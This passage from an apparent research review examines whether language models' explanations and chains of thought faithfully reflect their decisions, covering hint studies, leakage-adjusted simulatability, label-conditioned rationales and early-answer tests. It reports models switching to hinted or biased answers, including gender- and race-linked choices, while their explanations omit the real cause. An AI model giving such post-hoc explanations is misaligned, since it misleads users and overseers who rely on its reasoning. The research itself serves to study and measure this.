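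On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was the "new" one, and on creative writing Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points. Neither model's explanations mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations on the factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points, so acknowledging a bias doesn't remove it. On creative writing, its choices shifted by 29 points, but only 5% of its explanations mentioned the dates. It is probably easier to explain a preference for a story without mentioning its date, since there are many other things to praise.

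### Suggested answers that the explanation leaves out

A suggested answer is similar to a stated gold label because it tells the model which answer is supposed to be right. Turpin, Michael and colleagues made tests with suggested answers well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering (their chain of thought) didn't mention it.

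*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the experiment to 12 open models, when a hint had changed the answer in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

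Young gave models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that all pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning should have acknowledged the hint. Models switched in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably do better.

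Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other models. The results for the five hints given as text depend a lot on the method.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
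| The grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search counts any mention of the professor's opinion, while the Sonnet judge decided whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the opinion and then write an argument for the same answer that appears to stand by itself. A post-hoc rationalization would look like this, and the phrase search would still count it as acknowledging the hint. Young suggests that more explicit hints are also part of the reason DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in the earlier one.

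Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, of 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer, the model acknowledged it only in the reasoning in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. The text beside the final answer is the closest equivalent to a joint model's rationale. The hint may be left out because a short answer can't include everything, but the reader still doesn't find out why the model chose that answer.

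More recent small models also usually fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, tested models on 2,000 questions with hints such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options." When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B named it as a reason 22.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 12.0% of the time, after a correction for chance. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion reduced these figures to 1.9% and zero. The instruction may have discouraged them from mentioning the opinion even when it still influenced them.

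How a hint reaches a model also affects how often the model acknowledges using it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their cues revealed a user's outlook, such as liberal or conservative, and didn't suggest a correct answer. When a model's answer followed the cue, they checked whether the model had stated in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer. Every model stated this less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the outlook from raw emails or browsing history. Tests that put a plain hint in the user's message may therefore make explanations look more complete than they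 would be in everyday use.

### What an omitted hint proves

A hint changes the probability of an answer, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the hint was responsible. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured the size of the effect by asking three small reasoning models each question hundreds of times. They found that a hint towards answer $i$ multiplies the odds of that answer by a roughly constant factor and leaves the other answers in the same proportions:

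$$p_{\text{hint}}(j \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(j \mid x)\, e^{\Delta} & \text{if } j = i, \\ p(j \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The shift $\Delta$ is the sum of one number for the source of the hint and another for the question and the suggested answer.

In the invented swing example, the model gives entailment a probability of 0.6, neutral 0.3 and contradiction 0.1. A hint towards neutral with $\Delta = 1$ changes these to about 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07. If a researcher samples one answer without the hint and one with it, the answer can change from "entailment" to "neutral" by chance. A second sample without the hint would be "neutral" 30% of the time, so more than half of these changes (0.30 / 0.54) would have happened without the hint. In those cases, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint hasn't left anything out. The correction that Luo, Nahian and colleagues borrowed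 from the 2025 study addresses this problem, and Young reduced it by having the models always pick their most likely next word.

Guo and colleagues also found that the reliability of a hint's source had little influence on the models' answers. A professor's opinion had the largest effect, but "my dog thinks the answer is (X)" had about as much effect as the same hint from a friend. Two of the models became more likely to choose an answer when it came from a predictor that the prompt described as always wrong, which should have ruled that answer out. They became less likely to choose an answer when told that "the answer is not (X)". At least for small models, naming an answer seems to make it more likely even when the prompt gives a good reason to reject it. A gold label would presumably have a stronger effect, because the prompt gives no reason to doubt it.

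*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It took problems that a model had got wrong, asked them again with a hint towards the gold answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. On these cases, a standard automatic measure of faithfulness gave results in the wrong direction for both models tested, Llama and Qwen. The paper cautions that switching answers without mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the model settled on the answer first and wrote the reasoning to fit.

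In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the whole method, arguing that every short explanation leaves something out, so omitting the hint may make it incomplete without making it false. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. Many of the same explanations, including over half for some models, counted as faithful under other measures, which test whether the written reasoning affects the answer.

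Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each explanation many times to see whether the hint would appear. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. More samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

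The distinction is reasonable, but the sampling result is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it about 90% of the time. A user normally sees one explanation, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. Omission is also a serious fault when the missing factor decided the answer. In an example that Luo, Nahian and colleagues take from earlier work, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, age and experience, but never gender. Some of those reasons may have played a part, but an employer reading them would not know that gender did too.

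*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out another limitation of planted hints, which is that they test one known cue and one expected effect. A model that reports a professor's opinion may still leave out influences that nobody thought to plant. The paper cites work in which models gave contradictory answers without any hint, such as "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and gave reasoning to support each.

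### Keeping only what survives a change of assumption

Luo, Nahian and colleagues propose changing the answer to fit the explanation. The model first answers and explains as usual. A second model lists the pieces of information in the question and deletes those that the explanation doesn't credit. The first model then answers the shortened question without seeing the original. In the hiring example, the explanation never credits gender, so the second model deletes it and gender can no longer affect the choice.

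On the questions with hints, the correlation between the effect of each piece of information and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Much of this improvement follows from the design, since a deleted hint has no effect and gets no credit. The method is useful when the uncredited information is irrelevant or unfair. But an explanation can also fail to mention something important, such as a patient's allergy, and the method would delete that too.

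Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, train a small model to flag unsafe requests to a chatbot and highlight the words responsible. To get example words for training, they asked GPT-4o-mini why each request was considered safe and which words suggested this, and separately asked why it was considered unsafe and which words suggested that. For "How to kill someone?", GPT-4o-mini should reject the assumption that the request is safe and accept the assumption that it is unsafe. If it does both, the words that appear in both answers become the explanation. If it accepts the wrong assumption, the request gets no highlighted words.

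This exploits the weakness of NILE's generators. Asking a model to argue for both labels reveals whether it will argue for either one, and if it does, Islam and Surdeanu discard its explanations. They never tell GPT-4o-mini which label is correct, but they use the gold label afterwards to decide which answers to keep. The training data therefore only includes explanations for requests that GPT-4o-mini judged correctly under both assumptions, and these are probably the easier ones.

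Words that survive both questions don't depend on how the question was framed, but they may still not be what led GPT-4o-mini to its judgement. Islam and Surdeanu tested the finished guardrail more directly by hiding the words it highlighted. On one dataset, its F1 score for detecting unsafe requests fell from 87.8 to 66.1 without the top word and to 37.8 without the top three. The highlighted words therefore matter to the guardrail's decisions, but part of the drop would occur in any good detector, because removing "kill" from "How to kill someone?" leaves a request that isn't obviously dangerous.

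## Is a jointly produced explanation tied to the label beside it?

A joint model outputs a label and an explanation together, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model chose the label. The studies below generally find some connection between the two, though an explanation that only repeats the label would score just as well on several of their tests. Better evidence comes from checking whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other questions.

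### How well explanations point to the correct label

In their work on pipelines, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared two T5 models, each with 220 million parameters. One was a joint model that generated the label before the explanation, and the other wrote explanations from the input alone, with no labels even in training. To compare the explanations, they trained a third model, the reader, to pick the correct label from only a human explanation and, for CoS-E, the answer choices. They then gave the reader explanations from both models.

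| | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's accuracy, human explanations | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Reader's accuracy, joint model's explanations | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Reader's accuracy, explanations written without a label | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
| Joint model's own label accuracy | 90.81% | 64.84% | 55.61% |

The joint model's explanations pointed to the correct label more often on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that training on labels is important for writing good explanations. They suggest that the gap is small on e-SNLI because it has about 550,000 training examples for only three labels, so even a model that never sees a label can learn what supports each one. By contrast, CoS-E v1.0 has 7,610 training examples and 6,387 different answer options.

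The bottom row suggests a simpler reason for the joint model's advantage. The joint model writes its label first, and its explanation usually reveals that label, so the reader finds the correct label about as often as the joint model did. If the joint model had written only "the answer is" and its label, a competent reader would have scored 90.81%, 64.84% and 55.61%, slightly better than with the real explanations. The comparison therefore mostly measures how well each model predicts labels, and a model trained to do that should be better at it.

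Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested a reader model given both the input and the explanation. On CoS-E v1.0, a model given only the question was right 69.16% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90.42% with human explanations but fell to about 63% with the joint model's explanations and 57% with explanations generated without a label. The reader model was trained on human explanations, which usually support the correct answer, so it probably followed the models' explanations even when they supported a wrong one. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a wrong label.

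### Two tests of the link inside the model

A joint model could choose labels and imitate human explanations through separate processes. Wiegreffe and colleagues designed two tests for this. In one, called robustness equivalence, they disturbed the input and checked whether the label and the explanation began to fail at about the same point. If only one failed, separate processes probably produced them.

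Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent each input word and raised the noise level in steps. They counted how many labels changed and measured how much the explanations helped the reader. One CoS-E question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. Up to a noise variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave a reasonable explanation. At 20, it wrote fragments of the question, followed by "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy fell most sharply between 15 and 20, and the explanations were least helpful at 20. The other datasets gave similar results, and the researchers conclude that labels and explanations are strongly associated.

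This is a weak test because so much noise seems to stop the model from writing normal English. At the highest noise levels, label accuracy fell to zero, well below chance, because the model no longer wrote the marker that separates the label from the explanation. Two unrelated skills in the same network would probably fail together under these conditions, since both depend on the same damaged input. Putting the label first also creates some agreement, because an explanation that follows a nonsense label has nothing sensible to explain. A more informative test would use just enough noise to change one valid label to another.

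In the other test, feature importance agreement, they checked whether the same input words matter for both outputs. They estimated the importance of each word from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in the word's representation would change the model's output. If $x_i$ represents input word $i$ and $\ell_k$ is the model's score for the $k$th word it writes, the importance of word $i$ is

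$$\sum_k \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell_k \rVert_1.$$

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured each input word's importance for the label by summing over the label's words, and its importance for the explanation by summing over the explanation's words. They then hid the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of words throughout the dataset and trained a new model on what was left. Hiding the words most important for the explanation reduced label accuracy more than hiding random words did, but less than hiding the words most important for the label. Hiding the words most important for the label also harmed the explanations more than hiding random words did.

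But random words are an easy baseline to beat. In the hamburger question, "hamburger" and "friends" would matter for almost any task, including translation, while a random choice would often hide "a" or "with". A fairer baseline would use the words that matter for an unrelated task on the same text. The researchers also trained a new model each time, so the test shows which words are useful for learning the two tasks and is less direct evidence of how the original model used them.

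Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both tests as checking necessary but not sufficient conditions for faithfulness, so a model can pass them with an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a model labels the swing pair neutral because "mother" is common in neutral hypotheses, then writes that "woman" does not imply "mother". The word "mother" matters for both outputs, and noise that obscured it would disrupt both, so the model would pass even though it did not choose the label by comparing "woman" with "mother".

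### Does the explanation help an observer, apart from leakage?

Hase and colleagues measured how much explanations help an observer predict the model's own label, whether or not that label is correct. An explanation can help just by revealing the label, as most human explanations do, so their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability, adjusts for this.

They used it to compare four types of model, all built from T5. In the two-stage models, one network generates the explanation, and another takes the explanation and the input and predicts a label. The first network either receives only the input or generates a separate explanation for each possible label, much as in NILE. In the shared models, a single network learns to label and to explain through separate prompts. It generates the explanation from either the input alone or the input and its predicted label.

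The observer was another T5 model, trained to predict the first model's label from the input and the explanation. During training, Hase and colleagues randomly removed one or the other, so that the observer could also predict the label from either one alone. They counted an explanation as leaking the label if the observer could predict the label from the explanation alone.

For each item $i$, let $u_i$ be 1 if the observer predicts the model's label correctly from the input and explanation, and 0 if not. Let $b_i$ be the same for a prediction from the input alone. The score for a group $G$ of $n_G$ items is the average improvement:

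$$\text{LAS}_G = \frac{1}{n_G} \sum_{i \in G} (u_i - b_i).$$

The overall score gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, however many there are of each:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak the label. On those items, the observer's accuracy rises from 0.80 without the explanation to 0.95 with it. On the other 20, it falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Overall accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.86, a gain of 0.10, but the adjusted score averages the two groups' changes, 0.15 and −0.10, and is 0.025. The unadjusted gain hides the drop in accuracy when explanations don't leak the label.

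The table gives the scores in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns show the observer's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation.

| Source of explanation | Adjusted score, e-SNLI | Adjusted score, CoS-E | Accuracy, e-SNLI | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 98.36% | 90.11% |
| Shared, input only | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 93.72% | 81.05% |
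| Shared, input and label | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 99.97% | 92.31% |
| Two-stage, input only | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 93.87% | 82.21% |
| Two-stage, input and label | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 99.84% | 88.53% |

Models that saw a label before explaining it scored higher than their label-blind counterparts in all four comparisons. The intervals overlap only for the shared models on CoS-E. Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random seeds and found the same order in all four comparisons, although scores varied a good deal between seeds. For example, the shared label-blind model scored −15.83, −5.55 and −4.66 on e-SNLI.

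The shared label-blind model did badly because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. This is unsurprising, since a model that explains without seeing its label may write an explanation that supports a different one. A model that writes its explanation after the label has an advantage because it already has the label the observer is trying to predict. The result shows that seeing the label helps a model explain it, but not that the explanation describes how the model chose the label. It also doesn't support giving a model the gold label, since the label-conditioned models were explaining labels they had predicted themselves.

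### What the adjustment leaves in

The adjusted score prevents explanations that leak the label from dominating the average, but leaking can still raise the score. In the invented example, suppose the model replaced all 80 leaking explanations with bare statements of its label. The observer's accuracy on those items would rise to 1.00, an improvement of 0.20. The adjusted score would double from 0.025 to 0.05, even though those 80 explanations would no longer explain anything.

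In a similar case from the experiment, a CoS-E question asked where John found an old water hose near a car. The choices were a garden shed, a hardware store and a garage. The two-stage model explained, "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses." This explanation is false and does little more than name the answer, but it got the highest possible score for a single item because the observer could predict the model's answer only when given the explanation.

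Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found the same weakness when they generated deliberately poor explanations. Their task was natural language inference with photos as premises. A generator given the photo, the hypothesis and the label got an adjusted score of 0.047, while one given only the label got 0.068. An explanation written from the label alone can't describe anything specific about the photo or the hypothesis, so a faithfulness measure should have ranked it lower.

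The score also depends on the choice of models. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with a larger model, RoBERTa, on e-SNLI, the score for human explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09. The two-stage model that saw labels still scored highest, at 4.74, but with an interval of ±9.68. The intervals can be wide because the non-leaking group counts for half of the score however small it is. When the observer can infer the label from nearly every explanation, as it apparently could for this type of model on e-SNLI, that group is so small that a few unusual items have a large influence on the score.

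Three of the researchers checked the observer by making the same predictions themselves for 600 items. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the observer's (0.53), but their item-level scores correlated much less (0.29). The researchers could tell the label from 87 of the 214 explanations that the observer classed as non-leaking, so many of these did leak the label to a human reader.

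Hase and colleagues also tried training the shared models to write explanations that help the observer without leaking the label. They rewarded an explanation for making the model's label easier to predict from the input and explanation together, and penalized it for making the label easier to predict from the explanation alone. With the more stable of two training methods, leakage from the shared label-conditioned model on CoS-E fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. However, only one of the four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, an improvement from −15.83 to −10.08 for the shared label-blind model on e-SNLI. The score was still negative, so the explanations still misled the observer.

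### Should the explanation depend strongly on the label?

One view is that an explanation should change whenever the label does, since it should explain that particular label. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* builds this into training. The researchers started with only 100 labelled and explained examples per class, and trained a predictor to choose labels and a rationalizer to explain a given label. They used these two models to label and explain thousands of new inputs, then trained a joint model, the student, on the results.

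To make the rationalizer depend on the label, they added a term called masked label regularization. During training, they sometimes hid the label and rewarded the rationalizer for being as uncertain as possible about what to write. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(e \mid x, y) - \lambda H(e \mid x),$$

where $H(e \mid x)$ is the entropy of the explanation when the label is hidden. Entropy is highest when every possible next word is equally likely. For the swing pair, the rationalizer should assign a high probability to the child-and-daughter sentence when it sees "neutral", but have no idea what to write when the label is hidden. The researchers gave the new term a very small weight, with $\lambda = 0.0001$.

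They then made each model explain every possible label for each input and counted how often all the explanations differed. They used e-SNLI; ComVE, in which a model picks the nonsensical statement from a pair; and ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with more detailed explanations than those in CoS-E.

| Model | e-SNLI | ComVE | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint model | 76.8% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
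| Student, without the new term | 86.5% | 54.8% | 93.9% |
| Student, with the new term | 95.7% | 74.7% | 95.8% |
| Rationalizer, without the new term | 97.8% | 69.9% | 95.3% |
| Rationalizer, with the new term | 99.4% | 84.8% | 96.8% |

For nearly half of the ComVE items, the ordinary joint model gave the same explanation whichever statement was labeled nonsensical, so that explanation can't have been a good one for both labels. The rationalizer, which receives the label as input, was more responsive to it than the student, which writes the label and then explains it. The new term made both models more responsive to the label.

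But an explanation can depend on the label and still be useless. A rationalizer would score 100% if it used one stock sentence for each label, or if it changed only a single word between labels. The assumption behind the new term is also questionable, because the same fact can be relevant to more than one label, as in the earlier item about an author's hunches. A model penalized for explanations it could write without knowing the label may learn to avoid such facts.

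The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped another model predict the student's label. With the new term, the gain rose slightly on ECQA, from 17.96 to 18.19 points, and on ComVE, from 0.73 to 0.90, but fell on e-SNLI, from 6.01 to 4.54. The average fell from 8.23 to 7.88. (The paper lists the earlier average as 7.62, which would make this an improvement, but the individual results give 8.23.) Making the explanations depend more on the label therefore didn't clearly make them more informative about it.

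Sia and colleagues raise a similar objection to the tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues. If changing the label is enough to change the explanation, a model will score high on a test of association whether or not its original explanation was faithful. In their experiment with poor explanations, an association score of this type was 0.788 for explanations written from the full input and 0.630 for those written from the label alone. The full-input explanations scored higher, as they should, but 0.630 is a high score for explanations written without the photo or the hypothesis.

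### Testing the logic of an explanation

Sia and colleagues propose testing an explanation by rewriting the hypothesis to follow the explanation's logic, then checking whether the model's label for the new hypothesis is consistent with the explanation. Suppose a model labels "The dog is barking at the girl" as entailed by a photo, and its explanation is that a dog is an animal. If its labels follow that relation, it should also label "The animal is barking at the girl" as entailed.

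An explanation of a contradiction usually says that one thing is not another. Replacing the wrong thing in the hypothesis with the right one should turn the contradiction into an entailment. A neutral label needs two rewritten hypotheses, one that should be entailed and one that should stay neutral. The score is higher when the model's probabilities for the new hypothesis are closer to the expected label. The score ranked the poor explanations correctly, with 0.126 for the full input and −0.245 for the label alone.

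Sia and colleagues also checked their score against people's judgements. For each rewritten hypothesis, they recorded whether people agreed with the model's label, then measured how well different scores separated agreement from disagreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is none, their score reached 0.63 to 0.75 across the kinds of hypothesis, compared with 0.41 to 0.59 for leakage-adjusted simulatability. They acknowledge that their score did better partly because the comparison closely resembles how they calculate it. They also excluded cases in which people's labels didn't match the logic of the explanation, and the results were poor when they included those cases.

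The contradiction rule works only if the explanation gives the whole reason for the label, which it often doesn't. In one pair from Hase and colleagues, the premise describes a girl running and leaning over an object, and the hypothesis is "A boy runs into a wall." The explanation "A girl is not a boy" is a good reason to label the pair a contradiction. But replacing "boy" with "girl" gives "A girl runs into a wall", which the premise doesn't entail because it never mentions a wall. A model that had detected the difference between the boy and the girl would fail the test if it correctly labeled the new pair neutral.

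### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, extend simulatability to questions the model hasn't explained. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, then predicts the model's answer to the new question. It predicts once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. Because the observer knows the first answer both times, an explanation that only repeats the label gives it no new information.

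The experiment covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of the seven datasets describe people, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may leave their jobs. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. For the six datasets about people, the researchers took both questions in a pair from real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids impossible combinations such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. They randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so the results combine both orders.

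They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. For GPT-5.2, average accuracy across five observers rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. The observers had been wrong 27.50% of the time, so the improvement of 9.55 points was 34.7% of what was possible. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

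This is better evidence than the earlier tests, since the explanation has to contain something that applies beyond the label beside it. But how much the explanation helps depends on the observer. Accuracy rose by about 12 points with Qwen3-32B as the observer but by only 5 with Gemini 3 Flash. Without explanations, the weaker observers predicted too often that a small change in the question would change the answer. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from correcting the observer's tendency to predict changes rather than from revealing how the model decides.

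An explanation can also make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened for 15.1% of the explanations from Qwen 3 0.6B and for about 6% to 9% of those from the leading proprietary models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. This reversal could be due to chance, since the researchers collected only one answer for each question, but Claude Opus 4.5 reversed its choice in the same way.

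Explanations were least helpful on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so an observer would have done better to ignore its explanations. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall on the other datasets. Across all the datasets, an observer that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for observers that read its explanations.

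Some explanations also left out personal characteristics that may have affected the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the description was changed to a Black, divorced woman with the same job, the model predicted that she earned less. Its first explanation hadn't mentioned race or marital status, although the example can't show which of the two mattered. Across the income questions, though, changes in race, sex or age weren't linked to more misleading explanations, while changes in education and occupation were, perhaps because models are poor at describing how they weigh several relevant factors.

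Any sensible explanation of an answer might help an observer, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table compares the gains.

| Model family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
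| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

For every model family, observers predicted a model's answers to related questions better from its own explanations than from another model's, and the differences were statistically significant. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet's emphasized low pay for someone of her age and education. In the related question, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

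Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they make decisions. But another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the observers didn't depend on such knowledge. The remaining advantage may not depend on it either. If GPT-5.2 generally treats a short time in a job as a warning sign, that belief could shape both its explanation and its next answer, even if it wrote the explanation afterwards without access to how it had reached its first answer.

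## Has the model settled on its answer before it writes the explanation?

An explanation may still be a post-hoc rationalization even if the model isn't given the gold label and writes the explanation before its answer. Before writing anything, the model processes the whole question, turning each token into internal numbers called activations. These may favour one answer so strongly that nothing the model writes will change it. Researchers test for this by asking for the answer early, tracking the model's confidence as it writes, or predicting its final answer from its activations. They often find an early answer on easy questions, but less often on questions that need several steps.

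A predictable answer isn't necessarily a settled one. In the notation used earlier, the probability that a model ends up with answer $\hat{y}$ is

$$p(\hat{y} \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\, p(\hat{y} \mid x, e).$$

Suppose a model always gets 17 × 24 right when it writes out the steps but can't do the multiplication without them. The probability that it will answer 408 is then close to 1 before it starts writing, even though the answer depends entirely on the steps it writes. Researchers therefore have to test what the model would answer with a different explanation, or with none, to find out whether it has already settled on an answer.

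### Asking for the answer early

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this by cutting explanations short. They had a model with 175 billion parameters write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. Their score is roughly the share of these answers that differ from the one given after the full chain, averaged over the cuts, so 0 means cutting never changed the answer. The table shows five of the tasks.

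| Task | Early-answer score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three school science tasks but more than 60% of the time on algebra. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer without improving accuracy.

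Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using the text. The tasks ranked in almost the same order on this test as on the early-answer test.

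On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning first. If so, current models should settle on their answers even earlier for questions like these, though people also give them much harder ones.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the early-answer test to newer reasoning models, several from the Qwen3 family and GPT-OSS-20B. The answer stayed the same from before the first sentence of reasoning to the end for 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and for 87% to 99% of questions about which software tool to use. For mathematics problems with numeric answers, the figure was only 8% to 31%.

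The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, but this average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. On the numeric problems, the model changed its answer 81% of the time, or 76% after Datta and colleagues filtered out brief changes.

They also found that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change of answer, and they suggest that such text may be explanation after the decision. But we can identify the last change only in hindsight. A model may check its work after that point and find no mistake, but the check would have changed the answer if there had been one. On three much harder benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, 32% to 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change.

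Interrupting a model may also affect what it answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that a request for "only the answer" may lead a model to process the question differently. Kang, Musker and colleagues argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that measuring the causal effect of a chain of thought changes that effect. Agreement can also happen by chance, since a blind guess among four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

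### Tracking confidence through the text

A model can become more or less sure of an answer without changing it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, therefore recorded the probability of the final answer after each step of the reasoning:

$$c_i = p(\hat{y} \mid x, e_1, \dots, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$th step. If the text only rationalizes a settled answer, $c_i$ should be high from the start and stay nearly flat.

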